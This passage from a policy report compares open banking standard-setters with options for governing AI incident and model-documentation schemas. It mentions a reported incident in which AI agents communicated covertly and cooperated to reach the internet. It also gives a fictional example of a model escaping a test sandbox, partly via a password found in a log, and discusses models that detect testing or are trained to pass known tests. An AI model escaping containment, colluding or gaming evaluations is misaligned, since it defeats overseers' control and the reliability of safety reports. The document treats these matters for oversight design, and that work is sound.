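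Industry groups wrote the missing standards. The Berlin Group, an association of European banks, payment companies and their trade bodies, produced a specification called NextGenPSD2, which became the most widely used. STET, a payments company owned by large French banks, wrote another that was popular in France. The Polish banking industry developed its own. A bank could also design its own interface instead.

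Even a shared specification allowed banks to differ. NextGenPSD2 lets each bank choose which ways of approving a request it supports. The bank can send the customer to its own website, ask for approval on a separate device, or let the customer enter their details in the data recipient's app. A budgeting app written for the first method would need more work before it could connect to a bank that offered only the third.

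Under this approach, regulators didn't need the expertise to write an API, and banks that already had a suitable one could keep it. A single bad decision by a central body also couldn't affect every bank in Europe. But the burden fell largely on data recipients.

The fragmentation came from the arrangement itself, and there would have been several standards even if every bank and industry group had done its job perfectly. Uneven enforcement was a failure of execution, because national authorities already had the power to act. In June 2020 the EBA published an opinion on which features of bank interfaces were illegal obstacles. In February 2021 it had to issue another, telling national authorities to make sure that banks removed the obstacles and to take further action against any that hadn't done so by the end of April.

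The Commission has since considered a single European standard, a choice that was easy to postpone in 2015. It decided against one in its 2023 proposals for new payments law, largely because banks had by then built interfaces that would be expensive to replace.

### America's recognised standard-setter

The United States already had a standard-setter, so the American regulator didn't create one. Banks, aggregators and financial technology companies founded the Financial Data Exchange (FDX) in 2018, and membership fees fund its work. Its API connected tens of millions of customer accounts before any federal rule required banks to share data.

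In June 2024 the CFPB issued a rule on how a standard-setting body could obtain official recognition. The body had to be open to all interested parties, including consumer groups, and balance their influence so that no single interest dominated. It also had to decide by consensus, allow appeals and publish its procedures. The CFPB worried that dominant firms might otherwise write standards that kept smaller competitors out.

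FDX applied, and on 8 January 2025 the CFPB recognised it for five years. The bureau did not have to approve each standard that FDX issued. A bank that followed one could cite this as evidence, though not proof, that it had complied with the main data-sharing rule.

A new president took office twelve days later, and the government soon stopped supporting the main rule. In August 2025, the CFPB asked for public comments on fees, security, privacy, and who may request data on a customer's behalf. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing the old rule while it worked on the rewrite. The CFPB sent the rewrite to the White House a year after asking for comments.

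The court's order left FDX and its standard in place, but recognition is much less useful now because a bank has little need for evidence that it complied with a rule nobody can enforce.

FDX is not to blame for this. The main disputes were over fees and the limits of the CFPB's authority, and would have arisen whoever wrote the technical standard. The arrangement was weak because the standard's legal force depended entirely on one agency's rule. The CFPB made this worse by acting late. Congress passed the underlying law in 2010, but the bureau finished the main rule less than three months before a change of administration.

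Still, the American standard survived when the rule collapsed, because the companies that used it were paying for it and had their own reasons to keep it going. The other models haven't had to survive a similar loss. If an Australian government abolished the Data Standards Body, somebody would have to find new money and staff before the next version of the standard could appear.

### Britain's replacement

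Britain is now designing a permanent successor to Open Banking Limited, provisionally called the Future Entity. The FCA, the financial regulator, set out its plans in *Design of the Future Entity for UK Open Banking* (August 2025). The successor should be a non-profit company and the country's main standard-setter for open banking APIs. It would also run the directory of approved firms, certify interfaces and monitor their performance. It would not be a public body or have enforcement powers.

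If a bank's interface kept failing, the new company could record the failures and report them to the FCA, but only the FCA could compel the bank to fix it. This removes part of the old trustee's conflict, because the organisation that writes the standard would no longer act on the regulator's behalf against the banks that fund it. Some of the conflict would remain, because the company would still judge whether banks had followed its own standard and might be slow to notice when the standard was the problem. One respondent to the consultation suggested having one organisation write the standards and another handle oversight and the directory. The FCA rejected this because two bodies would cost more to govern and could pursue conflicting aims.

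The proposed board looks like a direct answer to White's findings. A seven-member committee would appoint it, with two members from banks, two from data recipients, one representing consumers, one representing business users, and an independent adviser. The directors would include non-executives and would have to act independently of any other job they held in the industry. Advisory groups and a consumer panel would present the views of particular interests to the directors. The FCA also agreed that somebody other than the board should review what the company does, since a board is unlikely to recommend shrinking its own organisation.

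Funding would also change. HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation* explains that the nine banks currently pay for the standard. Under the regulators' proposed model, banks and data recipients would share the fixed costs according to size, measured by the number of API calls. Firms that wanted extra services would pay for them separately. Respondents pointed out that a bank could lower its bill by making its interface harder to use, and that the largest contributors might expect the most influence.

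The FCA can't yet order anyone to set this company up. In December 2025 it named two organisations that wanted to lead the work, Open Banking Limited and the Smart Data Group, and asked the industry to agree on one of them (FCA's *Process to establish a Future Entity* (2025)). Most, but not all, of the firms that replied preferred the same candidate. The FCA then hired the consultancy KPMG to run a more formal comparison, in which a panel from across the industry scored both proposals.

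Open Banking Limited won in all six categories, scoring 63.88 points out of 76 against its rival's 46.00, according to KPMG's *Open Banking Future Entity Industry Evaluation Recommendation Report* (2026). Panel members praised its experience and practical plan. Some doubted its independence or worried about cost overruns, understandably, given its history. Trade associations called the result "decisive, clear and unambiguous" in their *Joint industry letter on the Future Entity UK Open Banking* (2026). That is a fair description of the scores, but the contest decided only who should organise the design work. KPMG stressed that the result did not settle who would run the finished body.

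Open Banking Limited was a somewhat ironic choice, because White had recommended that nobody responsible for the old failures should help design the successor. However, she objected to individuals, and the company has since changed its leadership and governance. It also has no formal say over the result. Its *Supporting the industry-led design of the Future Entity for UK Open Banking* describes the company's role as neutral facilitation, with participating firms making all the decisions.

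Those firms have to pay to take part. Contributions start at £750 for a data recipient with annual turnover below £5 million and at £1,500 for a small bank. Few companies would stay away because of fees this low. Staff time is a more likely obstacle, and firms that join late may find that the group has already made some early decisions.

In July 2026 the government confirmed that Open Banking Limited would convene the next stage. It also promised to lay the necessary legislation before Parliament by the end of the year (Duncan, *Updates on Open Banking Future Entity and framework in Mansion House speech*, 2026). The proposals would let the FCA regulate the new company and give it monitoring and enforcement powers (Simmons & Simmons, *Payments View*, 2026). Consultation on them closed on 6 October. In September the group steering the design appointed Ezechi Britton as its independent chair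 (bobsguide, *Ezechi Britton Appointed Independent Chair to Lead Design of UK Open Banking*, 2026).

The handover between the new company and the FCA will need particular care. White's "cracks" appeared because the CMA and the banks could each assume that the other was watching. A company that can only report poor performance and a regulator that depends on its reports could end up in a similar position, unless the rules specify how bad a bank's record must be before the FCA has to respond.

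## Who should set the schemas for AI reports

California would probably need another law to add a compulsory item to its incident form, while New York's new office can add one by rule. In the EU, the Commission drafts the incident template for high-risk systems, but independent experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models. These arrangements are recent, so changing them would still be fairly easy.

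### Seven criteria

Open banking's record supports seven criteria for a standard-setter, each drawn from a specific problem:

| Criterion | The problem behind it |
|---|---|
| Technical skill | The CMA set Britain's deadline and budget without enough advice on how hard bank systems are to change |
| Independence from the firms that report | Banks held most of the seats on the group that first planned the British standard |
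| Seats for people who use the reports | Australian banks had to supply data that nobody had a clear plan to use |
| Separation of writing from enforcement | Britain's trustee ran the company that wrote the standard and judged whether banks had followed it |
| Scheduled revisions | Australia issued 20 versions in three and a half years |
| Published reasons | Australian banks couldn't tell whether anyone had considered their warnings about cost |
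| Dated reviews of the body itself | The CMA extended Britain's project three times without asking whether its structure still made sense |

It is hard to find people with both technical skill and independence in AI, because few people outside the developers know how frontier models fail. The author list of *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's approach by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, suggests how small the field is. One of its writers has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but a rule that excluded everyone with ties to a developer might leave too few people to do the work.

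Giving users of the data seats on the body that sets the schema probably matters more in AI than it did in banking, because an official who receives a vague incident report may not know what is missing. The officials who have to act on the reports should therefore help write the schema.

### What the candidates have produced

The obvious candidates' work so far gives some idea of how they would maintain AI reporting schemas, though none of them was set up to do that.

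| Candidate | Main relevant output | Time taken | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's legislature | SB 53, with four items for incident reports | January to September 2025 | Legislators, with advice from an expert group |
| EU AI Office | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | September 2024 to July 2025 | Independent chairs and about 1,000 participants |
| New York's office | Registration portal | Opened in November 2026, over seven months after the governor signed the final act | State officials |
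| NIST, the US government's standards agency | AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide | July 2021 to January 2023 | More than 240 organisations |
| CEN-CENELEC, Europe's main formal standards organisations | Draft standards for high-risk systems | Requested in May 2023; missed the April 2025 deadline | Experts sent by national standards bodies |
| ISO, the international standards organisation | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within a company | Published in December 2023 | National delegations |
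| Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers | Agreement to share safety information | July 2023 to March 2025 | Member companies |
| OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | Common reporting framework for AI incidents | About two years, to February 2025 | Government and outside experts |

Legislatures have the best claim to decide what companies must do, but they are poorly placed to maintain a reporting form. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for the documents developers publish. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends this restraint in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. But on its page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, California's Office of Emergency Services calls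 for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and the law's four broad items won't produce much standardisation.

California's Department of Technology must consider outside views, technological developments and international standards in its yearly advice on SB 53 (California Governor's Office, 2025), but the legislature can ignore that advice or take a long time to act on it. Congress has been even slower. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

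A regulator can revise a form much faster, if it has the staff. New York's office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*, 2026). It can draw on its parent, the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has both rulemaking and enforcement authority. The Attorney General's new AI unit, which EconoTimes describes as separate from the office, only partly reduces the overlap between those two roles.

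The EU AI Office avoided some of these problems by asking outsiders to write the Code of Practice. Independent chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups and published three drafts for comment. They finished about ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May 2025, which is still quick for a document of this kind. The Commission and the member states then judged the code adequate. Participation was broad but perhaps unequal. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that model developers had separate workshops with the chairs.

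The arrangements for maintaining the code are weaker. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of companies that signed the code, which discusses how to apply it consistently. This is a sensible way to find out which requirements are unclear. As a standard-setter, the taskforce would lack independence and seats for users, since its members are the companies that file the reports. It also excludes developers that didn't sign the code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025.

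NIST has strong technical skills and open procedures, and it cannot punish anyone. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. A draft federal bill from earlier in 2026 would have sent incident reports to CAISI and required its director to recommend changes to key definitions every year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

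NIST's main weakness is political. It is part of the Department of Commerce, and the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. If federal priorities changed, the government might drop a schema that NIST had written for state laws. The administration also has a poor record of publishing its reasons. In August 2026 it reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for frontier developers but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which is critical of the administration.

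CEN-CENELEC and ISO have established procedures for comments, votes and revisions, but they are slow. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years. The first of the European standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, reached public comment only in October 2025, and the Commission gave the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Companies can also more easily afford to send experts to years of meetings than charities can. These organisations are better suited to things that should rarely change, such as vocabulary. Their work can already influence California's reports, because a large developer's published framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains.

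The Frontier Model Forum has excellent access to technical knowledge but no independence from the firms that report. It would be useful for testing a draft form on real incidents, but it shouldn't have the final say on what the form contains.

The OECD is the most neutral candidate. Its framework has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, and the European Commission wants its own incident template to match the framework wherever possible, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Governments outside the EU could use the framework too. However, the OECD can't compel anyone to report, and it designed the framework for all kinds of AI incidents, so the framework would need extra fields for frontier models. The OECD also works by agreement among dozens of governments, so it is unlikely to revise a form quickly.

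### The case for splitting the work

No candidate meets all seven criteria. Lawmakers could still meet them by dividing the job, and the argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Deciding what reports are for, who must file them and which facts are essential is a political choice, because it imposes costs and penalties.
2. The rest of the schema needs regular revision by people with technical skill.
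3. The people who revise it should not work for a company that files reports or decide whether a company has broken the law.
4. Unelected experts should not be able to create legal duties on their own.

If these claims are right, the law should set the reports' purposes and minimum fields, a separate body should maintain the schema, and a regulator should approve each version.

Few people would dispute that legislators should set the minimum. SB 53 does this, and so would the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The bill includes three of SB 53's four items, omitting the short description. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could add fields by regulation and set the format, after public notice and comment. That covers much of the proposed split, but the bill has no separate body to maintain the schema. It would also require a yearly review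 of the rules for safety frameworks, but not of the incident form.

The need for regular revision is easier to question, because some fields will hardly ever change. Others will, as the Hugging Face hack illustrates. According to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), the hack involved many AI agents that found an unintended way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. A form from a few years ago would probably have had a field for the model's name but not one for whether several copies had cooperated.

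The need for a separate body is the most doubtful part of the argument. A regulator could write the schema itself and leave enforcement to the Attorney General, which would prevent the worst conflict of interest at no extra cost. That would probably be enough if only one authority received reports. But California, New York, Illinois and the EU all need much the same information, and none of them can set the schema for the others. A shared body could write one schema that each regulator then approves for its own law. The body should be small, perhaps five or six staff inside an existing institution, since only a handful of companies would use the schema.

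The Code of Practice suggests that the split can work. The AI Act lists the minimum contents of a developer's technical documentation, independent experts drafted the detail, and public authorities assessed the result. But the Code has no permanent independent group to maintain it. The AI Office could fix this by keeping a few of the drafting chairs on contract and adding representatives of national authorities and of firms that build on the models.

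In the United States, New York is the most realistic place to start because its office already has the power to make rules. California could help with the technical work. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for AI auditors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The version that became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) instead has the Government Operations Agency convene working groups to identify AI safety standards, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. One of these groups could draft a reporting schema for New York to adopt by rule, starting from the OECD's list of fields.

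Suppose a California official wants to add the date on which a developer discovered an incident. The official sends the maintaining body a request, explaining that the date is needed to decide whether the company reported on time. The body asks developers what the field would cost and tests it on a few past incidents. It then publishes a draft with its reasons. Each regulator has, say, 60 days to approve or reject the change and publish its own reasons. An approved field goes into the next yearly release. In California, the field would remain optional until the legislature made it compulsory or gave an agency the power to do so.

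### Capture, delay and blame

Developers know the most about their models and can easily spare staff for meetings, so they may end up writing the schema whatever the official rules say. Limiting their share of seats on the body that sets the schema would help. Requiring a regulator's approval would also help, but the regulator could only block bad proposals, not add awkward fields that the body never proposed.

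For this reason, a regulator should be able to ask the body to add a field, and to write the field itself if the body hasn't done so by a fixed date. Under the AI Act, the Commission could similarly have imposed common rules if the Code of Practice had been late or inadequate.

Developers' arguments about the schema will often mix public and private interests. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI supports matching state laws as a de facto national standard and warns against "policy creep". OpenAI is right that differing state rules waste effort. But a company that must fill in new fields also has a reason to call them policy creep, so the body setting the schema should judge each field by its use.

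Money can compromise independence too, even unintentionally. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face hack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news story reproduced by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. Writing a schema takes far less computing power than an investigation, so a standard-setter needn't accept free credits. A compulsory fee on large developers, collected by the regulator, would be safer than voluntary contributions because a company couldn't withdraw it after losing an argument.

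The objection about delay is stronger. Two bodies will usually take longer than one, and the first version of a shared schema could easily take a year. Reports can't wait that long, so the minimum fields in the law have to be usable without the schema. After the first version, yearly releases with an emergency route for serious faults would update the schema more slowly than a regulator acting alone but much faster than a legislature. The delay also has some value, because it would give developers time to build a field before it became compulsory.

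Splitting the work also makes it easier to pass the blame, and each body may assume that another is in charge, as happened in Britain. The law should therefore make the regulator answerable for the whole schema, including any decision not to change it. At fixed intervals, perhaps every three years, an outside reviewer should examine the body that maintains the schema, and that body should close unless the reviewer recommends keeping it.

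A well-governed schema won't make the reports true. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistle-blowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A better schema could make contradictions easier to spot, but someone with access to the company would still have to check the facts.

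### One report for several authorities

California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a developer can publish one of each for both states. Incident reports are harder to combine because they go confidentially to a different office in each state.

One solution is recognition, in which one authority accepts compliance with another's standard. All three states can already do this for federal standards, and Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the same basic procedure in each. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must first designate the federal standard by regulation, and the developer must then declare that it will follow that standard. The standard must be strict enough and must be intended to assess, detect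 or reduce catastrophic risk.

SB 53, as published by CounselStack, also requires the office to withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting these conditions. This protects California if the federal rules are later weakened, provided that the office monitors them.

However, the arrangement could leave California with less information, because the federal standard doesn't have to require any report to the state. A developer could comply fully without telling California about an incident. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send the state a copy when they file federally, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. California should attach the same condition to any designation if its lawyers think the office has the power to do so. Otherwise, the legislature should add it.

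Illinois goes further than the other two and can also recognise federal equivalents for its safety framework and audit duties. Morrison Foerster suggests that such clauses also help states protect their laws, because they make a court less likely to find that a future federal law has implicitly displaced them.

These clauses cover only federal standards. They don't let California accept a report a developer filed under New York's rules, so a shared schema would be useful even if Congress does nothing. The developer could fill in one form and send it to all three states, as long as it met the shortest deadline. The EU's draft template is more modest. It has a field for reports the company has made under other laws, which lets an official see that two reports concern the same event, but the company still has to file both.

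Another option is the FRONTIER Act, under which developers would report to the Department of Commerce, and any state attorney general could opt in to receive the same incident reports and sue over violations. In exchange, the bill would override state law on three functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A state with no AI law of its own would clearly gain, but New York might lose the ability to add fields that federal officials didn't want.

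Narayan proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. He argues that this would require no new legislation. The idea suits New York because its AI office is part of a financial regulator. It would also help states without a reporting law, whose residents could be harmed by an incident just as easily as New Yorkers.

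The platform would make delivery secure, but New York might get little in return. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", among others, but doesn't expressly mention other states. California's lawyers would have to decide whether a New York agency counts. To limit leaks, most states should probably receive a short summary, with technical details going only to those that can show they need them.

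If each state kept its own form, officials who shared reports would still have three differently worded accounts of one event. A common schema could include an incident number that the developer uses in every filing, so that officials in Albany and Sacramento can tell that the reports describe the same incident and don't count it twice.

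## What model documentation should contain

A shared schema could cover models as well as incidents. Developers subject to both EU and American state law write three documents about their models. The documents are easy to confuse because all three can discuss testing and risk.

The technical documentation describes how the developer built one model, and is mainly for regulators and companies that build on the model. The transparency report also describes one model, but it is public. The safety framework, called the frontier AI framework in SB 53, covers the company's general approach to risk, including how it protects unreleased models from theft. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

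A company can promise thorough tests in its framework without showing that anyone ran them. A reader needs the transparency report or the technical documentation to check.

### What the laws ask for

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act lists what technical documentation must contain. Section 1 applies to general-purpose models, and Section 2 adds requirements for those with systemic risk. The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* turns Section 1 into about three dozen items. SB 53 lists the contents of a transparency report but sets no format, and New York's RAISE Act requires an identical report. The last column below therefore shows which items would fit a fixed field.

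| Information | Annex XI | Code's form | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Not listed | Structured: legal name | Structured: website and means of contact |
| Model name and version | Not listed | Structured: identifier | Not listed |
| Release date | Yes | Structured: date | Structured: date |
| Inputs and outputs | Yes | Structured: tick-boxes, maximum sizes | Structured: languages, types of output |
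| Licence and distribution | Yes | Free text and links | No |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Free text, about 200 words, and a link to the usage policy | Free text |
| Architecture | Yes | Free text, about 20 words | No |
| Number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) | Yes | Structured: number or range | No |
| Training methods and design choices | Yes | Free text, about 600 words | No |
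| Training data | Yes | Structured: type, source, size. Free text: selection, cleaning, bias | No |
| Computing power and energy used in training | Yes | Structured: numbers | No |
| Risk tests and their results | Systemic-risk models only | No field | Free text, large developers only |
| Use of outside evaluators | Systemic-risk models only | No field | Free text, large developers only |

The form leaves room for free-text answers, whose recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words. It also gives some readers more detail than others, as open banking's permission codes do. The AI Office can see the number of parameters to two significant figures, while national authorities and companies that build on the model see only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion.

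The biggest gap is in evaluation results. The form has no field for them, and developers of systemic-risk models report them in a separate safety report, mostly in prose. SB 53 also accepts prose summaries. An official could therefore compare the size of two models in seconds but might need hours to work out whether their developers ran similar safety tests.

The private summaries about models used inside a company have even less structure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests four headings that would suit them: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

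### How complete and comparable disclosures are

The broadest recent evidence comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each adequate disclosure. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information. The average score was 41 out of 100.

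The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) isn't comparable with the 2024 average of 58, because only nine indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. The drop in participation is better evidence that companies have become less open. Only 30% of the companies contacted for the index agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

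Wan and colleagues' results on testing matter most for safety reports:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Tests of whether safeguards work | 3 |

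Companies have an obvious reason to publish capability scores, which help sell the model. Results of risk tests could help someone sue them.

IBM scored 95, so detailed disclosure is possible. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 28 and 46. But IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, and a company with a far more capable model has more reason to withhold details from competitors and from people who might misuse them.

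The index covers models that were current in May 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the EU could impose fines. It is therefore a baseline for judging these laws and does not show that they have failed.

Even when developers publish results, readers often can't compare them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B model, which scored 63.7 on a test of general knowledge in one report and 48.8 on the same test in another. The difference came from the software that ran the test, but someone who saw only the scores might think they belonged to two different models.

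Batzner and colleagues collected results in 31 formats for more than 22,000 models. Every format recorded the model's name, but on average only 23% of results included the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same project and found that 96.5% of about 50,000 results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, the results came from a single organisation. Among 181 sets of results from more than one organisation, 52% differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Developers also documented their tests worse than outsiders did. In 180 cases where both had tested the same model, the developers supplied none of the basic settings and the outsiders supplied 17%.

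The two studies share data, so they are not independent. Much of that data came from public leaderboards, so some of the missing settings may exist in documents that the database doesn't include. Most of the tests measure general ability rather than risk, but the problem is probably at least as bad for risk tests, which companies have less reason to publish in full.

Narrower studies also found large gaps. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored the model cards of 26 code-writing models on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as labour practices. The average score was 1.77 out of 5, and 55% of the items had no evidence.

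Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found uneven progress among 13 developers in documenting the effects of their models. The report draws on a review of more than 150 sources, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Partnership on AI warns that recent laws increasingly favour non-public disclosure. If so, public scores could fall even as regulators receive more information.

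### Broad or deep

A documentation law can require a little information about everything or a lot about a few things. Open banking has examples of both. *Lessons Learned from Australia and the United Kingdom*, a paper by Carr, Abeyratne and Melling published by National Australia Bank, contrasts Australia's breadth with Britain's depth. Australia planned a scheme for the whole economy, beginning with banking and energy, while Britain stayed with banking but added payments, including recurring payments of varying amounts.

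Carr and colleagues attribute much of Britain's higher take-up to this depth. Banks would benefit from a narrower scheme, but the paper also recommends extending the British one to other industries, so it isn't simply an argument for asking less of banks.

Australia's banking rules are also broad. They cover closed accounts and seven years of transaction history, although a budgeting app mostly needs recent transactions from accounts still in use. It is unclear how much these rare cases cost on their own. Heidi Richards's review for the Australian Treasury suggested permanent exemptions for some products, such as those with few customers or no identified use.

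The review also found that data quality is very hard to maintain unless people use the data regularly. The same would probably be true of an AI developer's answers on a long form that nobody reads.

A rare case in banking usually matters only to a few customers, while in AI the rarest events may be the most harmful. It could therefore be worth asking developers whether a model tried to evade their control, even if the answer is almost always no. Lawmakers should drop fields that wouldn't affect anyone's decision, but they shouldn't drop a field about a serious event just because the event is rare.

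For evaluations, this favours depth. Five test results with enough detail for someone to repeat them would be more useful than fifty bare scores.

Companies that sign the EU code must store their documentation for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Storing an old file costs much less than supplying old data through a live interface, which Australia's seven-year rule requires.

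### A record for one model

Suppose that Northfield, a fictional developer, tests version 2.0 of its model Heron before release. Heron makes 400 attempts at tasks inside a closed test environment, and Northfield counts how often it gets out. A machine-readable record of the test might look like this:

```json
{
  "record_id": "NF-041",
  "schema_version": "1.0",
  "previous_record": null,
  "model_id": "northfield/heron",
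  "model_version": "2.0",
  "evaluation": "Closed Environment Test",
  "evaluation_version": "1.3",
  "result": {
    "escapes": 12,
    "attempts": 400,
    "lower_is_better": true
  },
  "conditions": {
    "token_limit": 100000,
    "tools": ["terminal", "browser"],
    "safeguards": "on"
  },
  "evaluator": "developer",
  "test_date": "2027-02-10",
  "notes": "In 9 escapes, Heron used a password left in a log file."
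}
```

The token limit is the most text Heron can produce in one attempt, measured in words and parts of words. Several other features come from Batzner and colleagues' schema. Each test run has its own identifier, and the record includes whether a low score is good. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record, so the developer has to correct mistakes openly. New versions of the schema can add fields without changing old records.

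In May, Northfield trains Heron further on long coding tasks and calls the result version 2.1. It repeats the test with the old token limit and again with a higher one, because customers now give Heron longer tasks. The other test conditions stay the same.

| Field | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1, old limit | Version 2.1, higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| record_id | NF-041 | NF-058 | NF-059 |
| previous_record | None | NF-041 | NF-058 |
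| token_limit | 100,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| escapes | 12 of 400 (3%) | 28 of 400 (7%) | 52 of 400 (13%) |
| test_date | 10 February 2027 | 18 May 2027 | 19 May 2027 |

At the old limit, the escape rate rose from 3% to 7% after the extra training. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this rise is about 1 to 7 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Raising the limit added another 6 points.

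If Northfield had reported only the 13% result, readers could have seen that the token limit had changed, but not how much of the 10-point rise came from the training. Developers that change their test conditions should therefore also test the new model at least once under the old conditions.

SB 53 might not require Northfield to report any of this. A developer has to publish a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, and a large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. Northfield could call version 2.1 a minor update, even though the escape rate more than doubled. A duty to file a record for every released version would cover updates like this one.

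The public version of the record might have to leave out the note about the password, since it could help an attacker.

### Box-ticking and new risks

Fixed fields can encourage box-ticking. Earlier editions of the transparency index gave companies a point for any clear description of several capabilities, however general. Wan and colleagues decided that descriptions as broad as "text generation" were useless, so they now ask which capabilities the developer specifically optimised for.

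A fixed test creates a similar problem. Northfield could train Heron to do well on the Closed Environment Test without making it less likely to escape from other environments. The form could also miss new risks. The record has no field for whether Heron realised it was being tested, and that awareness could make the result look better than its normal behaviour.

These are good reasons to keep the fixed part small, but developers can easily abuse free text on its own. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A regulator could check "12 escapes in 400 attempts" against the test logs, but would struggle to prove that "we judged the risk to be low" was false.

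A small set of fixed fields with free-text notes avoids the worst problems of using either alone. The fixed fields let readers compare versions, and the notes can cover things nobody thought to ask about, such as a password in a log file. Somebody has to read the notes, but this is manageable while only a few companies develop frontier models.

If reporting is compulsory, the core fields should be mandatory, because developers could otherwise leave out their worst results. "Not tested" should be a permitted answer if the developer gives a reason. Reuel and colleagues let evaluators leave fields blank and show readers what is missing, because long checklists are a burden and few people have adopted them. That makes sense for a voluntary system, where a partial record is better than none.

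Redactions could work similarly. SB 53 lets developers remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. In a structured record, a redacted field would stay visible and be labeled as such, so readers would know which fact was missing.

None of this stops a developer from training a model to pass a known test. Changing the test questions each year would help, as long as developers ran both the old and new questions once at each change so that readers could still follow the trend.

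The notes can also show when the core needs to change. If several developers start to mention models that recognise when they are being tested, the body maintaining the schema could add a field for this in its next yearly release. It could also use that release to remove a field that nobody has used.

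## Which incidents must be reported, when and to whom

Model documentation covers what a developer planned and tested, but most incidents are unplanned, so lawmakers have to define them before seeing many examples.

Lawmakers who require incident reporting must decide six things: which events must be reported, what the deadline is and when the clock starts, who receives the report, what it must contain, how confidential it is, and what happens after the first report arrives.

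The table compares three laws with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

| Part | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Federal guidance |
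|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Same definition | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls; near misses |
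| Clock | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | No binding deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Affected parties, federal agencies, the public |
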